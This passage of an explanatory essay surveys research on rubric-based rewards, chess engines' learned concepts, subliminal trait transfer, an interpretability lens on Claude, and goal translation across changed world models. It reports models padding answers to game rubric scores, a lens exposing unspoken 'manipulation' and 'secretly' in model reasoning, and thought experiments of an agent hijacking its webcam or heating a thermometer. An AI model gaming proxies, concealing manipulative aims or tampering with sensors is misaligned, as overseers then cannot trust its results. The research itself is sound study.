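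Their first remedy compares answers separately in each group of criteria. The algorithm measures how far each answer is above or below the others on style, then on reasoning and so on, and averages these results with equal weights. An unusually concise answer can then gain as much as an unusually thorough one. On Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, this raised the average score late in training from 67.4 to 72.5. On HealthBench it raised the score from 53.8 to 55.7, about as much as dropout did, and the researchers note that the medical rubrics were more balanced to begin with. Answers still grew longer in the last third of training, but they stayed shorter than under the ordinary reward. Averaging the groups' raw scores instead lowered the Arena-Hard result to 64.8 because the groups with the widest spread of scores dominated the average.

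The second remedy is for qualities that the rubric lacks altogether. Xia and colleagues took a model that scores answers by overall preference, subtracted the part of its score that the rubric's groups could predict, and added the remainder as a further group. The combination reached 79.6 on Arena-Hard. The preference score alone reached 77.1, nearly ten points more than the rubric alone. Arena-Hard measures which answers a judge prefers, so the comparison favours a preference score, but the remainder does contain something missing from the rubric.

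A reader's choice between answers can affect training even if she can't say why she prefers one, but she can only react to what she can perceive. The farm owner would have preferred the larger harvest whether she filled in a rubric or chose between two reports.

### Scoring what should not be there

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that adding a criterion against padding and another against errors does little to fix a rubric that mostly rewards the presence of desired content. Their method instead treats an ordinary rubric score as recall, the share of the desired content that an answer contains, and adds a measure of precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct.

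A judge model decides which sentences help meet which criteria. The sentences that address a criterion share one credit equally, so six sentences that all recommend cool water get a sixth of a credit each. Sentences whose total credit falls below a threshold count as unnecessary. The reward, called FORK, is a weighted harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, which is 2PR/(P + R) when the weights are equal.

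Under this reward, the short answer about the burn scores about 0.89. Its precision is 1, because both of its sentences are necessary and correct, and its recall is 0.8. If the long answer has twenty sentences, of which five are necessary and correct, its recall is 1, its precision is 0.25 and its reward is 0.4.

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with this reward and several alternatives. The results below are for medical questions, with GPT-5.4 as the evaluator. The win rate is how often the evaluator preferred the trained model to the original.

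| Reward used in training | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | n/a | 2,432 |
| Ordinary rubric | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 9,195 |
| Rubric plus two general criteria | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 8,457 |
| Necessity and correctness of each sentence, without credits | 33.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 | 4,312 |
| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 3,533 |

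The two general criteria in the third row, written in plain English, require every part of an answer to be needed and every claim to be correct. The fourth row uses the same two ideas, but the judge applies them to each sentence, and the reward is the harmonic mean of that result and recall. The win rate rises from 4.3% to 44.0%.

The words were therefore adequate, and the difference came from how they were used in the reward. This is probably because failing two criteria lowers a long weighted sum only slightly, and because a yes-or-no verdict on a whole answer gives no credit for removing half of the padding. Raising the weights of the absence criteria already in the rubric also helped little, with a win rate of 8.5%.

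The win rates depend on the evaluator's instructions. Ryu and colleagues used the same instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues, which name correctness and conciseness, so the test closely resembles what FORK rewards. Under different instructions, FORK still did well, at 84.8%, but one of the variants they tested rose from 14.3% to 65.2%. The gap was smaller on science questions, where a version of FORK that slightly favours recall scored 61.5% and the ordinary rubric scored 38.6%.

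FORK also penalizes useful remarks that the rubric's writers did not foresee, because a sentence that doesn't contribute to a listed criterion counts as padding. If the short answer also told the woman to take off her ring before her finger swelled, its precision would drop to two thirds and its reward from 0.89 to about 0.73. A model trained this way learns to leave out warnings that nobody requested, which is good if the rubric is nearly complete but dangerous otherwise.

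### Criteria that people discover by looking

People often learn what they want from an answer by reading bad ones. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners design tests for a language model that picked out well-known people, companies and other entities from tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said one participant, who was unsure whether the model should be allowed to list Nike when the tweet contained only the hashtag #Nike.

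The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to grade outputs to work out what their criteria were. Shankar and colleagues called the resulting changes "criteria drift." They doubted that more time would end it, because a new model or prompt produces new outputs to react to. They compared this to a court of law, where new cases keep forcing the standard to be reconsidered.

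Some of the drift was less welcome. Two participants began by requiring every entity on the list to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to apply it to only most of the entities. They may have realised the rule was too strict, or they may have grown used to the model's faults. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar changes and also questions whether people had really changed their standards or were just adapting to the outputs in front of them. An overseer who revises her criteria to suit the system she is judging could end up approving whatever it does.

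Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) have since automated the useful part of this process. Their method, described in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, extends each rubric while the model trains. In their example, a question asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. Two answers get full marks, although one adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an irrelevant fact about solubility. To find missing criteria, a language model compares pairs of answers, one from the model in training and one from an earlier version, and turns any differences the rubric doesn't cover into new weighted criteria. Eight comparisons yield about eight new criteria per question.

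A short proof explains why this might help. Suppose the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, some in the rubric and some missing. Let g_U be the change that a training step would make to the model if the rubric were complete, and g_R the change that it makes with the existing rubric. Then

‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ c · ‖w_I‖₁

where ‖w_I‖₁ is the total weight of the missing criteria, ignoring signs, and c depends on the model in training. Finding a missing criterion and giving it the right weight lowers the limit on the error. But nobody can calculate how much error remains, because the total includes criteria that nobody has thought of.

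Compared with training on fixed, human-written rubrics, the method raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, from 46.4% to 55.0%. The gain was smaller on a version of the test that corrects for response length, from 28.0% to 30.4%. Accuracy on a set of hard science questions rose from 36.2% to 38.1%.

One of the new criteria rewards answers that avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", which fairly describes the fault Mahmoud and colleagues later measured. But the fault persisted when Ryu and colleagues tested their own implementation of the method on medical questions. Answers averaged 8,736 in length, against 9,195 with the ordinary rubric, and beat the original model's answers only 10.6% of the time.

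In later work, *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair defects in a rubric before training begins. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights criteria in response to the model's errors during training, while keeping to what the rubric's original writers intended.

### Omissions with ordinary names

The faults these researchers identified were padding, errors and irrelevance, all of which anyone could have named after reading a few answers. The rubric writers knew what a false claim or a tedious answer was, but they, left such faults out or gave them too little weight, or the judge applied their criteria carelessly. The experiments therefore show that lists of criteria are incomplete, but they give no evidence that human concepts are incomplete.

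These studies could not easily have produced such evidence. Mahmoud and colleagues found the omissions by having judges rate five qualities with everyday names, so a harm without a name would have affected the results only if it also made an answer seem worse in some familiar way. In Rezaei and colleagues' method, a language model extends the rubric, but it must write the new criteria in English and base them on something visible in one of the two answers. Xia and colleagues' remainder has no name, but it comes from preferences between texts that a reader can follow. All these systems were writing prose about subjects that people already understand, and nobody carried out a plan whose effects might take years to appear.

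A longer list of criteria would not have saved the town's mussels. Comparing two canal plans might have produced the criterion "the mussels survive", but the townspeople would have given it a weight of zero.

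## Do today's models use concepts that people lack?

Chess is a better place than rubric training to look for concepts that people lack. Players have written down what they know about the game for centuries, machines have long played better than any person, and each game has a clear result.

A machine can play better than people without having new concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes greater computing power and new reasoning with existing ideas from knowledge that people lack. But it also counts new reasoning with existing ideas as "superhuman knowledge", so the term covers some things that a strong player could follow as soon as she saw them.

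### From written criteria to a learned network

The chess engine Stockfish has used both human-worded criteria and learned ones. It searches through many sequences of moves and scores the position at the end of each. Its classical evaluation calculated this score with a formula built from chess concepts that experts had chosen, such as king safety and pawn structure. The formula worked much like a rubric, and the developers tuned it with test games.

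In August 2020 the developers added a neural network that could replace the formula. It takes basic facts about the position as input, and it learned from millions of positions that a moderately deep search had evaluated. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two test matches between the old evaluation and the new. In 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. It took about 63% of the available points, which corresponds to an advantage of about 93 points on the Elo scale of chess strength. In 40,000 longer games on more processors, the advantage was 89 Elo points.

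The gap grew as the developers improved the network and adapted the rest of the engine to it. Version 12 of Stockfish was the first release with the network, and according to the project's notes, it typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games against version 11 as it lost. When the developers deleted the classical evaluation from the code in August 2023, it was about 250 rating points weaker than the network, according to project documentation quoted in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*. An engine with that disadvantage would score roughly a fifth of the points in a match.

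Some of the 250 points may not come from the evaluation itself. In another forum thread, *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE* (2025), Jörg Oster objects that the developers had spent years fitting the search to the network, and that those changes may not have suited the old formula. The first matches in 2020 are better evidence because there had been little time for such fitting.

People still help choose the inputs to Stockfish's network, and some of these inputs reflect human concepts, but training determines how much each one matters. Version 18 gives the network information about which pieces are under threat. In version 19, the developers removed some of this information as redundant and added features for pairs of pawns, according to Stockfish's release notes.

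The experts' formula therefore missed much of what makes a position strong. This doesn't show that the network has any concept that would puzzle a player, because it might only be weighing king safety against pawn structure more finely than anyone managed by hand.

### Familiar concepts in a self-taught player

There is reason to expect machines to end up with many of our concepts, because they have to deal with the same world. Any good storm forecaster, for example, probably needs a concept like air pressure. If systems converge on shared concepts as they improve, the "messy" mismatch that worried Christiano and colleagues should become less likely. The theory of natural latents is an attempt to establish when such agreement is guaranteed.

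Language models are a poor test of whether AI systems use concepts that people lack, because they learn from human writing and may have absorbed human concepts from it. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a better test because it learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* used probes to look for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. A probe is a simple statistical model that tries to predict a concept, such as whether a king is safe, from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while choosing a move. After training, probes could predict many human concepts accurately. These concepts became predictable around the time AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly. A different method, which grouped activations without being told what to look for, also found several patterns that people could interpret.

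This lends some support to Lang and Forré's proposal to use a model's features in place of the overseer's, since in chess many human concepts can apparently be computed from the machine's. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the network, not that the network uses it to choose a move.

Probes also test only whether a model has a particular human concept. AlphaZero could pass every such test and still have many other concepts that no player has thought of.

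Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a hint of less familiar concepts in a 270-million-parameter network that plays chess at grandmaster level. A network computes in layers, each working on the results of the one before. The researchers could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which drive the network's superior play. They describe the deeper representations as "alien".

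However, accuracy may fall for more ordinary reasons. The network may have finished using the concept before the later layers, or may have combined it with others in a form that the detection methods do not recognise. To show that the later layers contain an alien concept, researchers would have to find one there and work out what it does.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero. Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible lines of play, choosing one and rejecting others. To find concepts that underlie a plan, the researchers compared AlphaZero's activations along the chosen line with those along a rejected one.

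Let z⁺ be the activations at some point along the chosen line and z⁻ those at the same point along a rejected one. A concept is a list of weights v, one for each activation, for which

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step of the comparison. The product v · z is a weighted sum that measures how strongly the concept is present. Many lists of weights may satisfy this condition, so the method picks the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which tends to leave most of them at zero. If the activations were (4, 7, 2) on the chosen line and (4, 3, 2) on the rejected one, a weight on the second number would be enough to tell them apart. Adding more rejected lines, which leave the chosen one at different points, rules out weights that fit by accident. For concepts that a plan avoids, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality.

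This procedure finds candidate concepts without anyone having to define them beforehand. The researchers then tested whether each concept could be taught by showing examples of it to another AI agent that did not know it. They kept the concept if the agent then learned more quickly how to play positions of that kind.

The researchers also checked that each concept was new. They ran 17,184 positions through AlphaZero's network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered, once for positions from its own games and once for those from grandmasters' games. In the two late layers they chose to study, AlphaZero's games covered more directions. At the input, the human games covered more, so the difference did not arise because AlphaZero's positions were more varied to begin with. The researchers kept concepts that carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in the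 human ones.

In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king. Most players would capture a pawn or piece with a rook and keep attacking. AlphaZero withdraws the queen to the back row to regroup on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. It would score lower on a rubric that awarded points for pressure on the enemy king.

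The researchers gave such positions to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The players first tried to find the best moves on their own, then studied AlphaZero's moves in examples of each concept, and finally tried to solve more positions. All four improved, and their comments indicated that they understood and appreciated the plans. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and small, and four players are too few to show how much people can learn this way.

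The AlphaZero study by Schut and colleagues is still the best evidence that a machine can have useful ideas that the strongest human experts lack. It is less certain how new those ideas are. Schut and colleagues say that the ideas often combine familiar chess concepts in ways that go against the usual principles. They suspect that AlphaZero is freer than people in judging which concepts matter in a given position, because people rely on habit. On that account, a grandmaster who overlooked the queen's retreat mainly lacked the readiness to apply a familiar concept in that position.

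The study also provides little evidence about ideas that people can't learn, because the researchers discarded whatever they could not teach to another program and then presented the rest to some of the world's best players. The human games are only a rough record of what people know, since a player may understand an idea but seldom get the chance to use it.

The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, not from definitions. Schut and colleagues found the concepts difficult to label without oversimplifying them. Their closest label for the one behind the queen's retreat was roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which would not work as a criterion because it also fits plenty of bad moves. This matters for an overseer because someone who has seen enough examples may be able to recognise a good plan but unable to write a rubric for it.

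The obvious solution is to coin words for these concepts. Schut and colleagues think that other fields may need new language to communicate machine knowledge, and that their chess study could do without it because champions are so good at picking up patterns. A word defined by a few dozen examples could go into a rubric like any other, but someone would have to notice that the word was needed, and the rubric's users would have to study the examples before applying it.

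### Why checkmate did not need replacing

Chess programmers abandoned their criteria for a good position but kept the goal of the game. Checkmate is as much a human concept as king safety, and it is defined the same way for a beginner, a champion and Stockfish. It remained the standard even for positions that nobody could evaluate. The developers used it to discover that their formula fell short, by playing tens of thousands of games and counting the results.

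The queen's retreat has an unfamiliar, or at least unexpected, cause, but its effect can be described in familiar terms. A spectator who doesn't understand the manoeuvre can still wait to see who wins. This suggests that an overseer should be more confident in criteria for outcomes than in criteria for the steps that lead to them, at least when the machine knows more than she does.

But chess makes this easy. The rules define checkmate exactly, and the result comes within hours at most. The developers could also repeat the experiment as often as they liked, whereas a city that changes how it flushes its water pipes cannot test the change 60,000 times and count how many people get sick.

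The goal in chess also leaves nothing out, unlike the scores in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, because a player, as a player, wants only the result. If she wins by giving up her queen, she has lost nothing she cared about. A canal that reaches the sea on time may still have wiped out the mussels, so finishing it cannot settle whether the plan was good in the way that checkmate does.

### A taste for wolves, carried by numbers

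Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that some language models passed on traits to other models through data in which no reader could find any trace of those traits. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it with several variations.

A researcher tells one model, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time, then asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. She discards any answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers and trains a second model, the student, on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when she asks for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats.

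A person who checked the training data against the criterion "contains no reference to animals" would approve every line. But later research makes it unlikely that the models share a concept of cat-like numbers that people lack. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced the effect to the places in the lists where teacher and student would have chosen different digits. When they excluded those places from training, the effect disappeared.

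Nief and colleagues show that the training method also matters. They kept the student's original weights fixed and trained a small addition to them, a common technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The size of the addition depends on a number called its rank. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a rank of 8 means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million, and a rank of 64 means training 128,000.

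The trait transferred best at an intermediate rank. A preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins never transferred. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the student's weights. A plausible explanation is that a small addition to the student's weights can reproduce the teacher's digits most easily by reproducing its preference, while training all the weights lets the student learn the digits without the preference.

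The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before each conversation. Nief and colleagues trained each student with the model's usual system prompt, which begins "You are Qwen", with the same text but the name ChatGPT, or with no system prompt. They then tested each student under all three conditions. The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned wolves when the teacher loved wolves and the rank was 32.

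| System prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with none | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| None | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

In each column, the student trained with the same system prompt has the highest figure. Much of the effect depended on a single word, the name "Qwen". Most of the preference for cats or eagles remained when the researchers switched on the trained addition only where the model was processing that name, but hardly any remained when they switched it on everywhere except there.

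These findings make subliminal learning look more like a quirk of training than a language that only machines understand. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile and unstable channel. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's commercial models, but Nief and colleagues could not determine whether the same is true of those models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

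The experiment still shows why judging causes is risky. Nobody could have written a criterion for the lists of numbers that would have revealed the student's preference for wolves. An overseer can detect it by asking an ordinary question about the outcome, "Which animal does the student like best?", but only if she asks under the right conditions. If she had trained the student as ChatGPT and tested it as Qwen, she would have counted wolves in fewer than one answer in a hundred and concluded that nothing was wrong, even though her question used the right concept.

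### What a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, examines which parts of a model's internal activity are ready to be expressed in words.

The researchers' instrument is the Jacobian lens. At each layer, the model represents its progress as a list of activations, h. A slight change to h alters the activations in the final layer, and with them the likelihood that the model will produce a given word, now or later in the text. The researchers measured this influence at many points in a thousand texts and took the average:

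J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

The fraction is the change in the final activations for a small change in h, and E stands for the average. Averaging lets the lens show what the model could readily mention in many contexts, instead of mostly what it was about to write. Each token in the model's vocabulary (a word or a piece of one) thus gets a direction in the space of activations. The researchers call everything that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can add up to the J-space.

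Many steps in the model's reasoning lie there. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 without mentioning a spider, but "spider" appears in the lens before the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions that required a similar unspoken step, such swaps produced the corresponding new answer 70% of the time.

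Yet the J-space typically held only 6% to 7% of the variance in the activations recorded when the model was about to discuss a concept. This small part had most of the influence on what the model said. In a test where the model thinks of an item and then names it, swapping the part inside the J-space put the substitute among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the researchers swapped the much larger part outside.

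The remaining 93% is an obvious place to look for concepts that people lack, but the examples the researchers examined there are quite ordinary. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Evidently it also kept track of the language outside the J-space.

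In another task, the model correctly broke lines of text at a consistent width, although no number appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the number appeared and the model answered 46. Anyone can understand line length, but the model used it without putting it into a form it could report. People also do many things they can't describe while doing them, such as balancing on a bicycle, without having any alien concepts.

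The study gives some support to the view that human words are adequate for today's models. Anthropic reports that when researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still interacted normally but lost its higher-order abilities. If complicated plans must pass through representations tied to words, an overseer may be able to read them there. The lens also revealed instances that had been missed. In tests of the models' behaviour, it showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" when the written output did not make these considerations explicit, and in a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick".

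The model also appears to share concepts across languages. When it gave the Chinese word for "big" as the opposite of "small", the English word appeared in the lens first, and replacing it with "long" changed the Chinese answer accordingly. This convergence occurred within one model trained on human languages, so it is weak evidence about systems that learn in other ways.

In Claude's late layers, abstract concepts give way to representations of the word the model is about to write. A similar change might explain what Lomasov and colleagues found in chess, if a chess network stops representing control of the centre once it only has to choose a move. This explanation doesn't require assuming that the network has replaced the concept with a stranger one.

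However, the lens could not have found a concept without a name, because it describes activations by single tokens from the vocabulary. An idea with no word would show up as loosely related words or not at all. The basic method also has trouble with familiar ideas that take several tokens. The tests of reasoning are biased toward named concepts too, because the researchers chose questions whose hidden step was something like a spider or a country, so that they could swap it for another. They showed that steps with names often pass through the J-space. It is still unknown whether a model can also plan with steps that have no names.

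### Harms that only a new concept would reveal

AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas led to advantages that any player could recognise, and the student models' hidden preference showed up as the word "wolf". No machine concept in these studies revealed a harm that people could not have described beforehand. This is only weak evidence that such harms are rare, because the researchers had to decide in advance what to measure and chose things they could name.

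The grandmaster study suggests a way to look for values that people lack. An overseer could judge a set of plans, learn one of the machine's concepts from examples, and then judge the same plans again. She would need all the relevant facts about the outcomes both times. Otherwise she might change her mind only because she had learned that a plan was less likely to work, which would not show that she had lacked a value. She might also change her mind only because she had come to share the machine's priorities, so she would need a chance to reflect and hear objections.

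This test would reveal nothing in chess, because new ideas about how to win don't change what counts as winning. But the people in the town with the canal might approve the plan at first, then withdraw their approval once somebody taught them what extinction is.

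## What happens to a goal when its concepts are replaced?

Stockfish's developers could discard their criteria for a good position because the goal of the game, checkmate, kept its definition. Other goals can lose their definitions when a system's concepts change. Suppose an engineer wants a machine to hold a room at a steady temperature. The machine models the world as classical atoms, so she defines temperature by how the atoms move. Later the machine switches to a quantum model. If that model doesn't contain atoms, her definition no longer refers to anything in it.

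In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. The machine can still predict the results of its actions, but it can't rank them until somebody translates its goal into the new terms. An overseer faces the same translation task when she judges an AI system that uses different concepts from hers.

Defining the goal by sensor readings would avoid the crisis, because the machine's sensors stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because a reading is only a proxy for what people care about, and manipulating the reading may be easier than achieving the real goal. A machine that only has to keep a thermometer at 20 degrees could put the thermometer in a heated box.

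### Carrying a goal into a new model

Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. Each consists of a finite list of states the world might be in, with probabilities for how each action changes the state and for what the sensors show in it. The goal is a utility function U, which assigns a number to each state of O₀. De Blanc looks for a map φ that takes each state of O₁ to a state of O₀, or to a set of probabilities over several states if no single one fits. The new goal is then

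U∘φ.

The machine translates a new state into the old terms and looks up its value there. If φ gives several possible translations, the machine averages their values.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the structures are identical, φ should match the models state for state, and if they are nearly identical, φ should come close to doing so. He expects near matches to be common because both models describe the same reality.

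To find such a map, de Blanc adds a second one from O₀ back to O₁ and compares the two models' predictions. We translate a new state into old terms, use the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translate the prediction back. The result should agree with the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict the same sensor readings. De Blanc adds up all the discrepancies, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another), and a program adjusts both maps to make the total small.

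He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle square almost evenly between the two old middle squares. The translated goal gives the right-hand end a value of 1 and every other square 0, as one would hope.

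This goal was easy to translate because the agent can recognise the right-hand end by sight. If the goal had been to stand in the second square from the left, the same map would give the new second square a value of 1 and the new middle square about 0.5. Whether the middle square should get half the value depends on why anyone wanted the agent in the second square. The procedure can't take that reason into account because it chooses φ without using U.

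### Two maps that fit equally well

Sometimes the structure of the models doesn't determine the map at all. Suppose a farm's control system sends waste water into one of two identical underground tanks. The owner's model has two states, East and West, for the tank receiving the water. "Switch" sends the water to the other tank, "wait" changes nothing, and the only sensor is a lamp that stays on as long as water flows. The West tank leaks into the well, so U(East) = 1 and U(West) = 0.

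The system learns its own model, which has two pressure patterns, p and q. Switching turns p into q and q into p, waiting changes neither, and the lamp is on in both. The current pattern is p.

| Plan | Value if p is East and q is West | Value if p is West and q is East |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 0 |
| Switch | 0 | 1 |

Both maps fit with zero total discrepancy, but they rank the two plans in opposite orders. If the system uses the wrong map, it will pour waste into the well and count this as a success.

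A compromise map that gives each pattern an even chance of being East would assign both plans a value of 0.5, so the goal would no longer favour either. It would also fit 8 bits worse than either exact map, one bit for each of the eight combinations of state, action and direction of translation. A program that minimises the discrepancy would therefore end at one of the two exact maps, and its random starting values would determine which.

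The owner could tell the tanks apart by their names, but de Blanc's method ignores names. A moisture sensor beside the well would break the tie if both models predicted its readings. Real models are rarely this symmetrical, but the best map's slightly better fit is not much reassurance if the second-best map reverses the goal.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also requires both models to be in a form that a program can compare state by state, and nobody has a person's concepts in that form.

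### Making diamonds in the wrong universe

A precise definition may not prevent the crisis. In *Diamond maximizer*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to build an AI that makes as much diamond as possible, given practically unlimited computing power. He chose diamond because physics seems to define it exactly, as an arrangement of carbon atoms. The article *Ontology identification problem* in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, explains why several designs for such an AI would fail.

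The article begins with an agent that considers every program, up to some length and running time, that could predict its webcam's output. The programmers know what each program's output means, because it has to match the webcam's. But the program's inner workings could take any form, so there is no general rule for counting the diamonds in them. If the programmers asked for pictures of diamonds instead, the agent could take over the webcam and show itself pictures.

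The next design keeps the agent's models easy to read by requiring every universe it considers to consist of classical atoms, as physicists imagined them around 1900. The agent can then count the diamonds in any future it considers. But the real world produces quantum effects, which a simple universe of classical atoms would not. The simplest explanation still open to the agent is that its webcam is connected to a gigantic computer, itself made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics. The agent would then try to maximise diamond in the universe outside this computer. It would not count the diamonds on Earth, because they contain no carbon of the kind in its definition.

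The agent applied an exact definition correctly, but the definition failed because it relied on a list of basic objects that turned out to be wrong. Most people would simply tell the agent that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and gives no formula for it. Even this commonsense fix involves choices. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons. A goal written before anyone knew about neutrons can't determine whether a carbon-14 diamond counts. The agent could ask its programmers, but it might first have to redefine "programmer" in its new concepts.

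Commenters on the article object that the problem comes from the choice of example. They argue that nobody should write a goal by hand using a fixed list of objects, and that a system that has learned from experience what "programmer" means can use the same ability again when its physics changes. This seems right about handwritten goals. Today's language models learned to use the word "diamond" without anyone pointing to a place in their networks. But a system that learns from examples can learn something other than what was intended, as a reporter trained on people's answers does if it becomes a human simulator.

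### What human values refer to

John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that people's values are about latent variables in their own models of the world, which they infer rather than observe directly. A woman who wants her neighbours to be happy infers their happiness from their faces and voices. She wants more than smiling faces, since a smile can be forced. She doesn't want a particular arrangement of molecules either, and people cared about happiness long before they had heard of molecules. She may also care about the happiness of strangers she will never meet or affect, so nothing she does will reveal how much it matters to her.

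A latent variable belongs to a model, and the model may be wrong. To adapt Wentworth's example, suppose someone wants the ghosts in her attic to be happy. An AI system that uses her model of the house will make bad predictions, but its own, better model contains no ghosts, so her wish refers to nothing in it. The pointers problem is to work out what it means for things in the world, or in another agent's model, to correspond to the variables in her model, and which things do, if any.

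The concept of a tree seems more likely than that of a ghost to have a counterpart in a very different model of the world. As Wentworth points out, even an alien with such a model could notice that the same pattern occurs in many places on Earth, and that examining one tree helps predict what the next will be like. If every good model has to make the predictions a concept supports, perhaps every good model must contain that concept in some form.

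This hope extends only to variables that people already have, so it offers nothing for unfamiliar values.

### When a translation must exist

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which this hope is justified. In its setup, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables, Λ_A and Λ_B. Under these conditions, Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever Bob's turns out to be.

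One of their examples is a gas that has settled to an even temperature in a closed container. X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated portions of the gas, and Alice's variable is temperature. It satisfies two conditions, at least approximately. Mediation means that once Alice knows the temperature, the details of one portion tell her nothing more about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

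Redundancy means that she can work out the temperature from either portion alone. For some functions f₁ and f₂,

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's and Bob's variables both satisfy mediation, so each fully explains what the two portions have in common. They prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable also satisfies redundancy.

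The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given any value of Bob's variable. But f₁(X₁) always equals f₂(X₂), because both are the temperature. If two independent quantities are always equal, neither can vary. Each value of Bob's variable therefore allows only one temperature, so his variable determines the temperature.

To see why Alice needs redundancy, suppose Bob's variable is a complete record of X₁. This is allowed because, once he has the record, learning X₂ adds no information about X₁. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so X₁ alone must determine her variable. Bob could equally have recorded X₂, so X₂ alone must determine her variable too.

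The rule for getting from Λ_B to Λ_A plays the same role as de Blanc's φ, but unlike Lang and Forré's linear translation, it can take any mathematical form. It preserves the engineer's goal if the quantum model makes the same predictions about the gas and explains what the two portions have in common. The waste tanks don't meet these conditions. The lamp is lit no matter which tank is filling, so no reading identifies the tank, and the owner has no guarantee that she can work out which it is from the system's model.

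The theorem also has an approximate version. In one example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether it landed mostly heads or mostly tails. She then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The two results nearly always agree. Someone who knows one batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the other, compared with 1 bit for a single toss of a fair coin. So someone who thinks only about the coin's bias can work out Carol's majority with an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits.

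Most of that uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair, which are uncommon if every bias is equally likely. But an AI system that searches through plans can seek out the uncommon cases if the translation overrates them. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), a follow-up to Wentworth's article, warns that an approximate account of what people value is almost never good enough to optimise. A small average error is therefore less reassuring when translating goals than when translating descriptions.

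### How far the guarantee reaches

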